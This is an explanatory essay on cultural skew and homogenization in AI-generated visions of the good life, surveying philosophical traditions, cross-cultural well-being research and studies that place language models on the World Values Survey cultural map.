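# Cultural skew and homogenization in AI-generated visions of human flourishing

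## What does it mean to ask an AI for several pictures of the good life?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that produce text by predicting how a passage continues. Anyone can type "give me ten different visions of a flourishing society in 2100" into a chatbot and have ten short descriptions within a minute. Such answers can show cultural skew, which means they favor the values of some populations over others. They can also show homogenization, which means their range is narrow, either among one model's repeated answers or across models from different companies. Both matter because a reader may assume the ten descriptions cover the full range of good futures.

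### Who asks for visions, and why

Many people who want such descriptions work on advanced AI and think that good futures get too little attention. Karnofsky observes in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that hardly anyone now describes or debates futures much better than the present, while dystopias get plenty of discussion. The Future of Life Institute cites the same shortage in *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* as its reason for rewarding hopeful stories. In July 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud helped convene a workshop on civilization after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there".

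The best-known visions come from leaders of AI companies. The Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, which announces a 2026 workshop on mapping positive futures, summarizes three of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress a century of biological progress into a decade, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects the end of all disease and radical abundance. These visions are mostly about medicine and wealth, and they don't describe what a healthy and rich person would do all day or who would govern.

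Other proposals are more political. Some writers expect abundance and easier bargaining to make cooperation more rewarding than conflict. Liberal pluralists want communities to pursue their own ideas of the good, with a right for anyone to leave. Others propose putting off permanent choices until humanity has reflected for longer, accepting a bounded share of the universe in a deal with AI successors, or having AI work out what people would want if they knew more. Almost all of this work comes from analytic philosophy and the circles around AI safety, so the human-written visions are already skewed before any model adds to them.

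Language models are used both to judge visions of the good life and to help write them. UtopiaBench is a proposed benchmark for scenarios that are good, specific and plausible. Its prototype ranks them with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players from their wins and losses, and a language model scores each new entry. If that model preferred one kind of society, its preference would bias the ranking. Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, argues that people need to think about the end goal to steer toward it, and recommends writing down in detail how the world should look in twenty years, then working with Claude to turn the notes into the story of a single day. In that exercise the person supplies the values and the model helps with the prose, whereas a model asked for ten visions without further guidance has to supply the values too.

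*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious demand, that AI systems stay safe and also support flourishing in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way". "Polycentric" here means that many legitimate bodies share the oversight. Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has so far tried to prevent harm. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, insist on many forms of flourishing because they fear paternalism, since a system with a hidden picture of the good life could push its users toward a few values and present this as kindness. They therefore ask for systems that can represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs among them, which a model cannot do if its ten visions are all versions of the same one.

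### Conceptions of the good

A conception of the good is a more or less worked-out view of what makes a person's or a society's life go well. Flourishing is a life going well as a whole, however that is understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cautions that the word "flourishing" can tilt discussion toward the idea that human beings have natural ends to fulfil. A comparison of visions needs the neutral sense, because an Aristotelian definition would settle in advance which vision is best.

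A slate is a limited set of conceptions of the good that people consider side by side. Research on collective decisions uses the word in a similar way. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method for condensing many free-form opinions into a few statements. A language model predicts how much each participant would agree with any new statement and writes statements to suit subsets of the participants. A voting rule then picks a slate that represents viewpoints in proportion to how common they are. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), notes that the earlier work produced five statements to represent the US population's views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. That slate was based on a survey of people's opinions, which a model doesn't have when it is simply asked for ten visions of the good life.

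Philosophers usually approach the good life through well-being, which is what is good for a person in itself rather than as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as the standard example of something that is good only as a means. A vision of 2100 that lists fusion plants and high incomes therefore does not state a conception of the good unless it also gives some idea of the lives that the electricity and money are for.

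The usual classification of theories of well-being, which goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has three families. Hedonism holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils their desires over its whole length. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Suppose that in 2100 machines keep everyone in lifelong bliss inside a simulation, although most people had asked for ordinary lives. A hedonist has to count this society a success. A desire theorist would object that people did not get what they wanted. An objective-list theorist could object even if everyone had volunteered, because the friendships and achievements in the simulation are not real.

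*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this classification and offers a broader one. Laukkonen and colleagues count perfectionism, the view that flourishing is the excellent exercise of human capacities, as a fourth family, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia places Aristotelian accounts under the objective list. The disagreement matters because someone who draws pictures of the good life from only three families may wrongly think the set is complete. Laukkonen and colleagues describe Buddhist traditions in which flourishing is liberation from craving and misperception. That fits badly with any theory on which a good life satisfies desires, since the aim is to be rid of many of them. Confucian traditions emphasize harmony, obligation to others and moral self-cultivation, and "relationships", as one entry on a list of personal goods, may not capture what they mean.

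It is also easy to confuse value pluralism with disagreement about the good. Value pluralism is a claim about value: there are many real goods, and they can conflict, as honesty and comfort sometimes do. Disagreement is a fact about people, who hold different views of what is good. A hedonist rejects value pluralism and can still see perfectly well that the neighbours are not hedonists. In the other direction, a value pluralist can write a single vision with room for pleasure, achievement, friendship and virtue. Laukkonen and colleagues sketch such a blend, in which virtues help people reach meaningful goals and the goals bring satisfaction and happiness. But the blend is itself one more conception of the good, and plenty of people would reject it. A slate of ten such blends contains one view. (Whether a slate should admit every view that people hold, or only those that thoughtful people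 could hold in good faith, is a further dispute.)

Language models seem prone to this substitution. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variation in model output, distinguishes variety across repeated answers from variety within a single answer that mentions several perspectives. It reports that current models tend to include several perspectives in one answer at the expense of differences between answers.

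### How a model produces an answer

A chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict text, using a vast collection of it. Given the opening of a sermon or a manifesto, a base model continues the text. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, often by rewarding answers that human or model judges prefer. Post-training tends to narrow the range of answers the model gives.

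At either stage the model is a set of probabilities. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures it as a tree. The request is the root, each branch adds one token (a word or a piece of a word), and each complete path is a possible answer. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it:

P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

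The software produces an answer by sampling, which means it draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and draws again. The same request can therefore produce different answers. If someone asks for ten visions in one answer, the model writes the seventh with the first six already in its text and can make it different from them. If they ask for one vision in each of ten separate conversations, the model starts each time from the same probabilities, without the other answers in its text.

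Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after the words "In 2100 people flourish because they" a model gives "choose" a probability of 60 percent, "belong" 30 percent and "worship" 10 percent. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. At a temperature of 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19 percent. Raising the temperature makes the unlikely words more likely, but "choose" remains the most likely at every temperature. The setting also affects every token in the text, including places where only one word makes sense, and Rios-Sialer cites research in which higher temperature added incoherence faster than novelty. Some users can no longer change the temperature, because Claude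 Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore any value they set, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

Researchers often measure how varied a batch of answers is by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They can then calculate the texts' average distance from the central point of the batch. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) did this for descriptions of places. The average distance was 0.734 for descriptions written by people and between 0.391 and 0.418 for those written by three models. The models' descriptions were also far more positive in tone. Describing existing places is a different task from imagining the future, so these figures illustrate the method but are only weak evidence of what a slate of visions would look like.

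### Skew without repetition, and repetition without skew

Most of psychology is based on studies of people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which psychologists call WEIRD. People who worry about cultural skew in language models are usually worried that the models lean toward WEIRD values.

One model might answer the opening request with ten societies that look nothing alike, including a federation of city-states, a network of orbital colonies, a post-work republic of artists and a return to small farms. If all ten define a good life as one the individual has freely chosen, and treat family, faith and inherited duty as optional, the slate is badly skewed, even though an embedding could place the texts far apart. A second model might describe, ten times in different words, a society of harmonious families in which the young honour the old and officials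 govern by moral example. That slate repeats a single Confucian vision, so it has no Western lean but offers no alternatives to a reader who wanted them. A third model might give ten versions of the city-state built on individual choice, and its slate would be both skewed and repetitive.

Researchers do not always distinguish the direction of a model's cultural skew from its loss of range. Dhingra combines them when summarizing earlier work as finding that models' values are "homogenized" in line with WEIRD societies. Rios-Sialer separates them, asking which norm the outputs drift toward and how strongly. The answers can differ between models, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

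It can even make the other worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, had six small open models play the part of people from 14 countries and answer multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They scored the similarity S of two answers between 0 and 1. On a five-point scale, for example, answers of 2 and 4 have a similarity of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. From S they built two measures:

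Alignment = average of S(model's answer as a person, that person's real answer)

Diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer as one person, its answer as a person from another country)

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models further on real survey answers, either from all the countries or from all except the United States and Australia. Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But diversity, which had been between 17.5 and 31.2 before the extra training, fell below 11 in every case. The human respondents scored 37.9. In one version of Google's Gemma-2, diversity fell to 0.5, meaning the model gave nearly the same answers whichever country its character came from.

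A question about how often people attend religious services helps explain how both results are possible. Among the human respondents, 39 percent chose the most common of the seven answers, and the retrained models mostly gave that answer too. Giving it for everyone matches many real people, which raises the alignment score, but it also removes the differences among the rest.

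## How much do people's ideas of flourishing differ across cultures?

Anyone who wants to check whether ten AI-written visions leave something out needs a reference set of human views. These views come partly from philosophical and religious texts and partly from surveys. People's survey answers often differ from the texts their societies honour.

### What makes a life go badly

Lists of goods from different traditions look alike because nearly all include kindness, wisdom and friendship. The traditions disagree more visibly about what counts as a failed life. For example, they might disagree about a surgeon who left her village at eighteen, grew rich, enjoys almost every day, seldom sees her parents, has no religion, and rates her satisfaction with life at ten out of ten.

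By the standards of much of Western psychology, that would be a success. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) describes the field's dominant model, in which well-being consists of life satisfaction, frequent positive emotions and few negative ones. Meaning, harmony and spirituality matter only to the extent that they improve those three. Krys and colleagues connect this outlook with utilitarianism and with the right to pursue happiness in the American Declaration of Independence. Under this model, the surgeon's life would go badly only if she became dissatisfied or suffered.

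Aristotle would need to know more about the surgeon to judge whether she is living well. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he calls the highest human good *eudaimonia*, often translated as "happiness", and identifies it with virtuous activity over a complete life. If the surgeon is brave, just and generous, and has the practical wisdom to act well, she may be living well. If she has arranged her life around money or pleasure, it is going badly however much she enjoys it. Aristotle also thinks terrible luck can ruin a good person's life, and gives the example of Priam, the king of Troy who lost his sons and his city in old age.

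The Confucian *Analects* give a central place to *ren* (humaneness), *li* (ritual and proper conduct) and *xiao* (devotion to one's parents). People become good by living up to their roles as children, parents, friends or officials. Harmony (*he*) comes from different people playing different parts well, and doesn't require them to agree about everything. On this view, the surgeon's neglect of her parents is a serious failure that success at work cannot make up for, and her score of ten wouldn't reveal it. *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies*, which reformulates happiness from a Chinese perspective, argues that the standard satisfaction scales may miss the relational, communal and moral sides of well-being.

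Ubuntu, a southern African word for humanness, is associated with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz turned it into a principle: an action is right so far as it promotes harmony and wrong so far as it produces discord. Harmony, for Metz, means that people share a way of life, think of themselves as "we", and care for one another's good. A surgeon may send money home to a village every month and still not share a way of life with the people there. On this view, the worst life is one of isolation and ill will. Jason van Niekerk disagrees with Metz and defends a reading in which the basic aim is to realize one's own humanity, with good relations as the means. In "The End of Ubuntu" (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argue that the ethic suited small, close-knit communities that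 have largely disappeared, and that South Africa's new elite revived it for its own purposes.

*Buen vivir*, Spanish for "living well", is the usual translation of the Kichwa phrase *sumak kawsay*, which comes from Indigenous thought in the Andes. Ecuador's 2008 constitution names it as a national goal, describes it as a life in diversity and harmony with nature, and gives nature legal rights. On this view, people live badly when they prosper at the expense of their community or the land, as a surgeon would if her wealth came from shares in a mine that poisoned a river. Ecuadorians disagree about what the goal requires. Rafael Correa's government, which had championed the constitution, paid for social programmes with oil money and in 2013 opened part of the Yasuní national park to drilling. Indigenous organizations objected, and in 2023 voters chose to stop the drilling.

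A Buddhist would distrust the surgeon's contentment itself, because she has grown attached to things she is bound to lose. In the sermon traditionally regarded as his first, the Buddha teaches that suffering (*dukkha*) arises from craving (*tanha*). Krys and colleagues add that, from a Buddhist perspective, pursuing happiness can make people neglect others.

Many Muslims would also distrust the surgeon's contentment, but for a different reason. Krys and colleagues describe an Islamic account in which people tend to forget the right path unless something keeps reminding them, and happiness can distract them from it. Chapter 103 of the Quran says that all people are at a loss except those who believe, do good works and urge one another to truth and patience. The medieval theologian al-Ghazali places true happiness in the knowledge of God. On this view, the surgeon's life goes badly because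 she has forgotten God, and enjoying it makes it easier for her to forget. Praising "spirituality" in a slate would not reconcile this view with the Buddhist one, because the Buddhist remedy is to let go of craving and the Islamic remedy is to submit to God.

### How happy do people want to be?

Krys and colleagues reanalysed two data sets to find out how much happiness people regard as ideal. One covered 12,819 people in 49 countries and the other 7,167 people in 41. Participants filled in the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a short American questionnaire, as they thought an ideal or perfect person would. In the larger data set, 97 percent considered at least a little happiness ideal, but only about 15 percent chose the maximum.

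The researchers also gave each country a WEIRDness score, based on individualism, schooling, technology, income and democracy. Across both data sets, this score had a correlation of 0.56 with the level of satisfaction people considered ideal. The correlation was still 0.51 after adjusting for how satisfied people actually were, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because happier people set higher ideals. Latin Americans, for example, are about as happy as northwestern Europeans but have lower ideals. Part of the difference between countries' ideals may arise because people in some cultures avoid the ends of a rating scale.

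The contrast between WEIRD countries and everyone else is too simple, because only some non-Western cultures seem to prefer moderation. *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), describes two studies that Hornsey, Bain and colleagues published in 2018. In the first, 2,392 people on average put their ideal levels of happiness, freedom, pleasure and several other goods at 70 to 80 percent of the maximum. Ideals were lower in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan than in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. The researchers attribute the lower ideals to holism, an outlook that accepts change and contradiction as part of life. The second study, with 6,874 people in 27 countries, included Indonesia and the Philippines, whose cultures are collectivist but not holistic. Neither country is WEIRD, but they ranked third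 and fourth for wanting the maximum.

The wording of a questionnaire also reflects an idea of happiness. *Happiness around the world* (Gardiner, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested two happiness scales on 15,368 people, mostly students, in 63 countries. The American scale includes an item on whether people are happier or less happy than their peers. The Japanese one, the Interdependent Happiness Scale, has nine items about harmony with others, freedom from worry, and being about as happy and successful as the people around one. The study also measured each scale's reliability, meaning how consistent people's answers were across its items. The American scale was more reliable in WEIRD countries, while the Japanese scale's reliability was unrelated to how WEIRD a country was. Both were least reliable in Africa and the Middle East, so adding an East Asian idea of happiness to a Western one still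 leaves much of the world poorly described.

### Calm, balance and harmony

In the 2020 Gallup World Poll, 74.3 percent of people worldwide preferred a calm life and 17.4 percent an exciting one, according to the World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony*. Psychologists often associate calm and harmony with the East, but the share choosing calm was 91.3 percent in Hong Kong and 37.5 percent in Vietnam, and most of the countries with the highest shares were African. The share was somewhat higher in poorer countries, perhaps because people with little security have less appetite for excitement.

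Another question was whether people should focus more on taking care of themselves or of others. In the WEIRD countries 44.6 percent of people chose others, compared with 25.4 percent in East Asia, the opposite of what we would expect if Asians were collectivists and Westerners individualists. In the Philippines 89 percent chose taking care of oneself, compared with 18.2 percent in Austria. The wording may explain some of this, since people can take care of themselves to avoid burdening their families.

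People in many countries also mention harmony when they define happiness in their own words. For *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016) asked 2,799 adults in cities of 12 countries, "What is happiness for you?" Inner harmony was the most common psychological definition in 11 of the 12, including Italy and the United States. But the word "harmony" covers different ideals. *Mental Balance in 116 Nations* distinguishes harmony within a person, between people, and with nature or the spiritual world. Most of the answers that Delle Fave and colleagues classed as inner harmony were about inner peace, balance or contentment. Someone could have all of those and still lack harmony as a Confucian or a defender of *buen vivir* understands it.

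Official statistics are beginning to cover other kinds of flourishing. In *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, a research review for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025) identified four neglected classes of measure: calm positive feelings, feelings that involve other people, social well-being and relational well-being. They also warned that few of the available questions have good evidence behind them. The OECD's *Cross-cutting experimental module and question banks* (2025) contains the trial questions that followed. One, which comes from a survey of New Zealand's Māori population, asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how their family is doing, which may differ from how they rate their own lives. Others, adapted from Bhutan's national happiness survey, ask whether people felt envious, forgiving or generous the day before.

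### The case for common ground

The largest study of flourishing, *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), starts from what cultures share. It surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and measured flourishing as the average of twelve answers, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. VanderWeele told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the first five are "nearly universally desired" and that people seek each for its own sake. That is plausible, and *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* offers some support, since the twelve answers mostly rise and fall together in the same data.

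The researchers got this agreement partly by leaving out what people dispute. VanderWeele and colleagues keep spiritual well-being out of the index because the world's religions understand it so differently, and they leave out communities and governments for a similar reason. The Islamic account and *buen vivir* differ from the others on these matters. Even people who value both health and character may disagree about which to give up when they can't have both.

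The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks for common ground in what people are able to do. *Creating Capabilities* (2011) lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with others, play, practical reason, and the ability to live with concern for animals and nature. In her view, a decent society secures a threshold level of each for everyone, and people decide whether to use them. A person who is fasting, for example, could eat but chooses not to, unlike a person who is starving. Nussbaum can therefore include a monk and a surgeon without ranking their lives, and she leaves each society room to spell out the details. Critics reply that the list is itself liberal, because practical reason includes forming one's own conception of the good. Someone who thinks a good life consists in obedience to God or duty to parents may not see why choice should be so central. Nussbaum answers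 that her list is a basis for politics and that people remain free to choose obedience. This is a good argument for tolerating many ways of life, but it doesn't show that people agree about which is best.

From surveys in dozens of countries, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz concluded that people's values form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. For instance, people who prize tradition and conformity tend to care less about novelty and independence, even in very different societies. In 2001, he and Anat Bardi also found that people in most countries rank benevolence, self-direction and concern for everyone's welfare near the top and power near the bottom. If Schwartz is right, largely the same values conflict across cultures, though people differ in which ones they prioritize. Krys and colleagues point out that enjoyment and pleasure lie across the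 circle from values such as inner harmony and meaning in life.

### Is there such a thing as a culture's view?

People within one country occupy very different places too. The Global Flourishing Study makes a rough calculation possible. With all 22 countries weighted equally, the published averages and standard deviations give:

Share of variation between countries = variance of country averages / (variance of country averages + average variance within countries) = 0.22 / (0.22 + 2.50) ≈ 8 percent

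The other 92 percent or so of the variation is between people in the same country. National averages ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading these averages as rankings, because people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently. The scores also measure how well people say their lives are going, so two neighbours who agree completely about what a good life is can still give different scores.

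Delle Fave and colleagues have more direct evidence about ideas of the good life. In their two Indian samples, religion or spirituality appeared in 1.4 percent of definitions of happiness from the Delhi area and 15.7 percent of those from Tamil Nadu, in the south. These were the lowest and highest figures in the whole study. Family came up in 61 percent of Norwegian answers and only 18 percent of Mexican ones, the reverse of what we would expect if Norwegians were individualists and Mexicans collectivists. The samples had only about 216 people each, and the Norwegians may simply have written longer answers, since they scored high in most categories. Still, a single "Indian view of happiness" would misdescribe at least one of the two Indian groups.

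An average can also describe an ideal that nobody holds. If half a country thinks the ideal life is calm and devout and the other half wants it adventurous and secular, the average is a mildly exciting life with some religion in it. A tradition's texts also don't establish what people in countries with that tradition believe. In South Korea, which has a long Confucian history, 77 percent told Gallup that people should focus more on taking care of themselves. A slate with one entry per country would have all of these problems. An entry for a particular conception, such as Metz's version of ubuntu, can describe what its defenders believe and where van Niekerk disagrees, without attributing either position to every South African.

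## Whose values do language models' survey answers resemble?

Researchers usually look for cultural skew by giving a model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, then finding the population whose answers are most like the model's. Most use the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. The seventh wave (2017 to 2022) has 290 questions. In one block of 19, people rate how justifiable divorce, bribery, euthanasia and other actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

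### A map with two axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to map the world's cultures on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Religious belief and respect for authority put a country near the traditional end, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. People at the survival end prioritize economic and physical security, while people at the other end prioritize personal freedom, trust and quality of life. Most rich Western democracies are toward the top right, and many African and Islamic countries are toward the bottom left.

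The standard version of the map uses ten questions. Five are for the vertical axis: how important God is to people, whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination, whether abortion is justifiable, how proud people are of their nation, and whether more respect for authority would be good. The other five are for the horizontal axis: whether people prioritize security over having a say, how happy they are, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether they have signed a petition, and whether they trust others. Several of these make little sense for a language model, which has no nation to be proud of and has had no opportunity to sign a petition.

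Inglehart and Welzel found the axes through factor analysis, which uses a few underlying scales to account for the correlations among many questions. According to a summary from KTH, a Swedish technical university, the two scales explain more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on the ten questions. That figure concerns national averages, and most of the variation in people's answers can lie within countries, as it does in the Global Flourishing Study. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) therefore goes too far when it states that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. The map also has no axis for harmony with nature or freedom from craving, so two countries could share a point on it and still disagree about what makes a life go well.

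### How a model gets a place on the map

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. The constitution is the written set of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Pourdavood tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 55 questions about religion, gender, tolerance, personal morality, politics and the economy, chosen because countries disagree about them.

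Pourdavood instructed the model to pick the option that best represented its view, without explaining, and asked it each question five times at a temperature of 1. Software converted 233 of the 275 replies to numbers. In nearly all the rest, the model refused to answer, typically writing that it had no personal beliefs.

The questions have different scales, so the next step is to express each answer relative to the countries' answers:

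z = (model's average answer − mean of the country averages) / standard deviation of the country averages

Suppose the country averages for the acceptability of homosexuality have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. A model that answers 10 has a z-score of 2.2, meaning it is 2.2 standard deviations more accepting than the average country. For questions where a high number expresses traditional or survival values, the sign of the z-score has to be reversed. Combining the z-scores for the questions on each axis then gives the model's two coordinates.

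Claude scored 0.44 on the secular axis and 1.88 on the self-expression axis. The nearest country, Denmark, scored 0.09 and 1.87. Claude's self-expression score was higher than that of all 90 countries, but only about 0.01 above Denmark's. Its secular score was close to Germany's and not extreme. That score is less certain than the self-expression score because many of the refusals were on questions about God, heaven and hell.

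A simpler method is to correlate the model's answers with each country's average answers, without using the map. Across the 52 questions that Claude answered at least once, the correlation was highest with Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and lowest with Libya (0.28) and Pakistan (0.29).

### From "Which Humans?" to 25 models

"Which Humans?" (2023), by Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues, was the first well-known paper to compare language models' survey answers with those of people in different countries. In 2010, Henrich and two other psychologists had coined the term WEIRD when they objected to colleagues who generalized about humanity from Western volunteers. He and his new co-authors made the same objection to claims that language models are "human-like". MacAndrew (2026) also takes up this question in *AI may sound human...but whose values does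 it reflect?* Atari and colleagues gave GPT models the World Values Survey and several psychological tests, and the models' answers clustered with those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. Tao and colleagues (2024) later found the same skew in five versions of GPT.

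National averages cannot show which people within a country a model resembles. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, and compared the probabilities models gave to each option with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and higher-income Americans. Base models leaned more toward lower-income and politically moderate Americans. Post-training seems to have changed which Americans the answers resembled, at least in those early models.

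The Economist published a much broader test in June 2026, with 25 recent models from American and Chinese companies. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, reproduces its main results. Most of the models were in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map, and they were generally further into it than the countries that share those values. The main exception was xAI's model Grok, which scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country. Despite this religious lean, the Grok models were as socially liberal as the others on a separate set of questions from a poll of American voters.

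The models also differed widely from one another, and their positions didn't follow their makers' nationalities. In *AI Worldviews*, Tunguz (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were in nearly the same place on the map. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were at opposite ends of the models' range from secular to traditional. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together and had the highest self-expression scores. Tunguz, a technology investor, attributes the similarities to shared training data and the differences to post-training. This is plausible, but positions on a map aren't enough to separate the two causes.

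A model's position on the map evidently depends heavily on which society wrote its training text. Talkie is a model trained only on text from before 1931. In The Economist's test, its answers rated God as extremely important, described it as "very proud" to be a citizen of Great Britain, and put more weight on law and order than those of any of the recent models.

### Does the language or the maker's country matter?

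If training text matters so much, a model might answer like Chinese people when its makers are Chinese or when asked in Chinese. China's government also requires models to embody "socialist core values". In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on a 36-statement moral questionnaire and the survey's 19 questions about justifiable actions. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries, using a correlation-like measure of similarity.

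All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, which 15 of the models answered in full, the average gap in similarity was 0.30. The published coefficients imply a gap of about 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones, so having a Chinese maker hardly mattered. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly. Questions about homosexuality, casual sex, hitting children and claiming benefits dishonestly contributed most to the gap. On the moral questionnaire, the gap came mainly from statements about caring for people who suffer, which the models and the Americans rated higher than the Chinese participants did.

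Haslett and colleagues report a weakness in the moral questionnaire as a test of nationality. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so even a model that perfectly reproduced the average Chinese answers would appear closer to Americans. However, this tilt toward Americans was much larger for all 20 models than for the Chinese average, and the World Values Survey questions did not have this problem.

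*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a short workshop paper, seems to contradict this. In it, Western models prioritized "Autonomy" and Chinese models prioritized relational values such as "Harmony". But Kan and colleagues compared models with each other, whereas Haslett and colleagues compared them with people. A Chinese model could put more weight on harmony than American models do and still be closer to the average American than to the average Chinese person. The choice of questions may also matter, because harmony hardly comes up in a survey block about bribery, divorce and casual sex.

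A model's survey answers can change a good deal between languages without coming closer to the views of the people who speak them. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English and in two forms of written Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. This result and Haslett and colleagues' finding that language made little difference can both be true, although they look contradictory.

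Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found this pattern on a larger scale. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 13 questions about justifiable actions in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The answers varied between languages, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between WEIRD countries and the rest also shrank, mainly because of the questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers in every language stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries. (Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction. In one passage they describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, which is hard to square with their finding that people in WEIRD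 countries are the more permissive.)

The pattern differed on other subjects. The model's answers were harsher on fare-dodging, tax cheating and bribery than those of people in most countries, regardless of language. This looks more like the caution of a corporate assistant than the outlook of any culture. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write the replies, rather than give their own views. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Another model labelled each imagined reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with opinion in the countries where people speak the language and with opinion in the United States. In English, all six models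 were closer to the United States than to the English-speaking countries taken together. Five of the six leaned towards American opinion in Dutch and three in Danish, but none did in Portuguese. As their language skills improved, Google's models matched local values better, while OpenAI's matched them less well in Dutch.

The language of a question can strongly affect a model's answers when one outlook dominates the text available in that language. According to The Economist, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, Hannah Waight and co-authors asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. A model answering in the local language may therefore repeat the views of whoever controls the local media, which may differ from those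 of the local population.

Language also affects tone. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages. Software labelled the values Claude expressed in each, such as encouragement or accuracy, and the researchers adjusted for the topic, the task and the values users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, most rigorous in English and Russian, and most deferential in Arabic. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of its quality. The differences concern how Claude treats people more than what it tells them about religion or family. The study's four scales captured only 15 percent of the variation in the values. The Decoder adds that a Claude model assigned the labels, so Anthropic could not fully rule out a bias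 between languages.

### Do models have stable answers at all?

A person who tells an interviewer that God is very important will probably give the same answer if the interviewer rewords the question, but a model may not. A model that tends to pick the first option will look devout when "very important" is listed first and secular when it is listed last.

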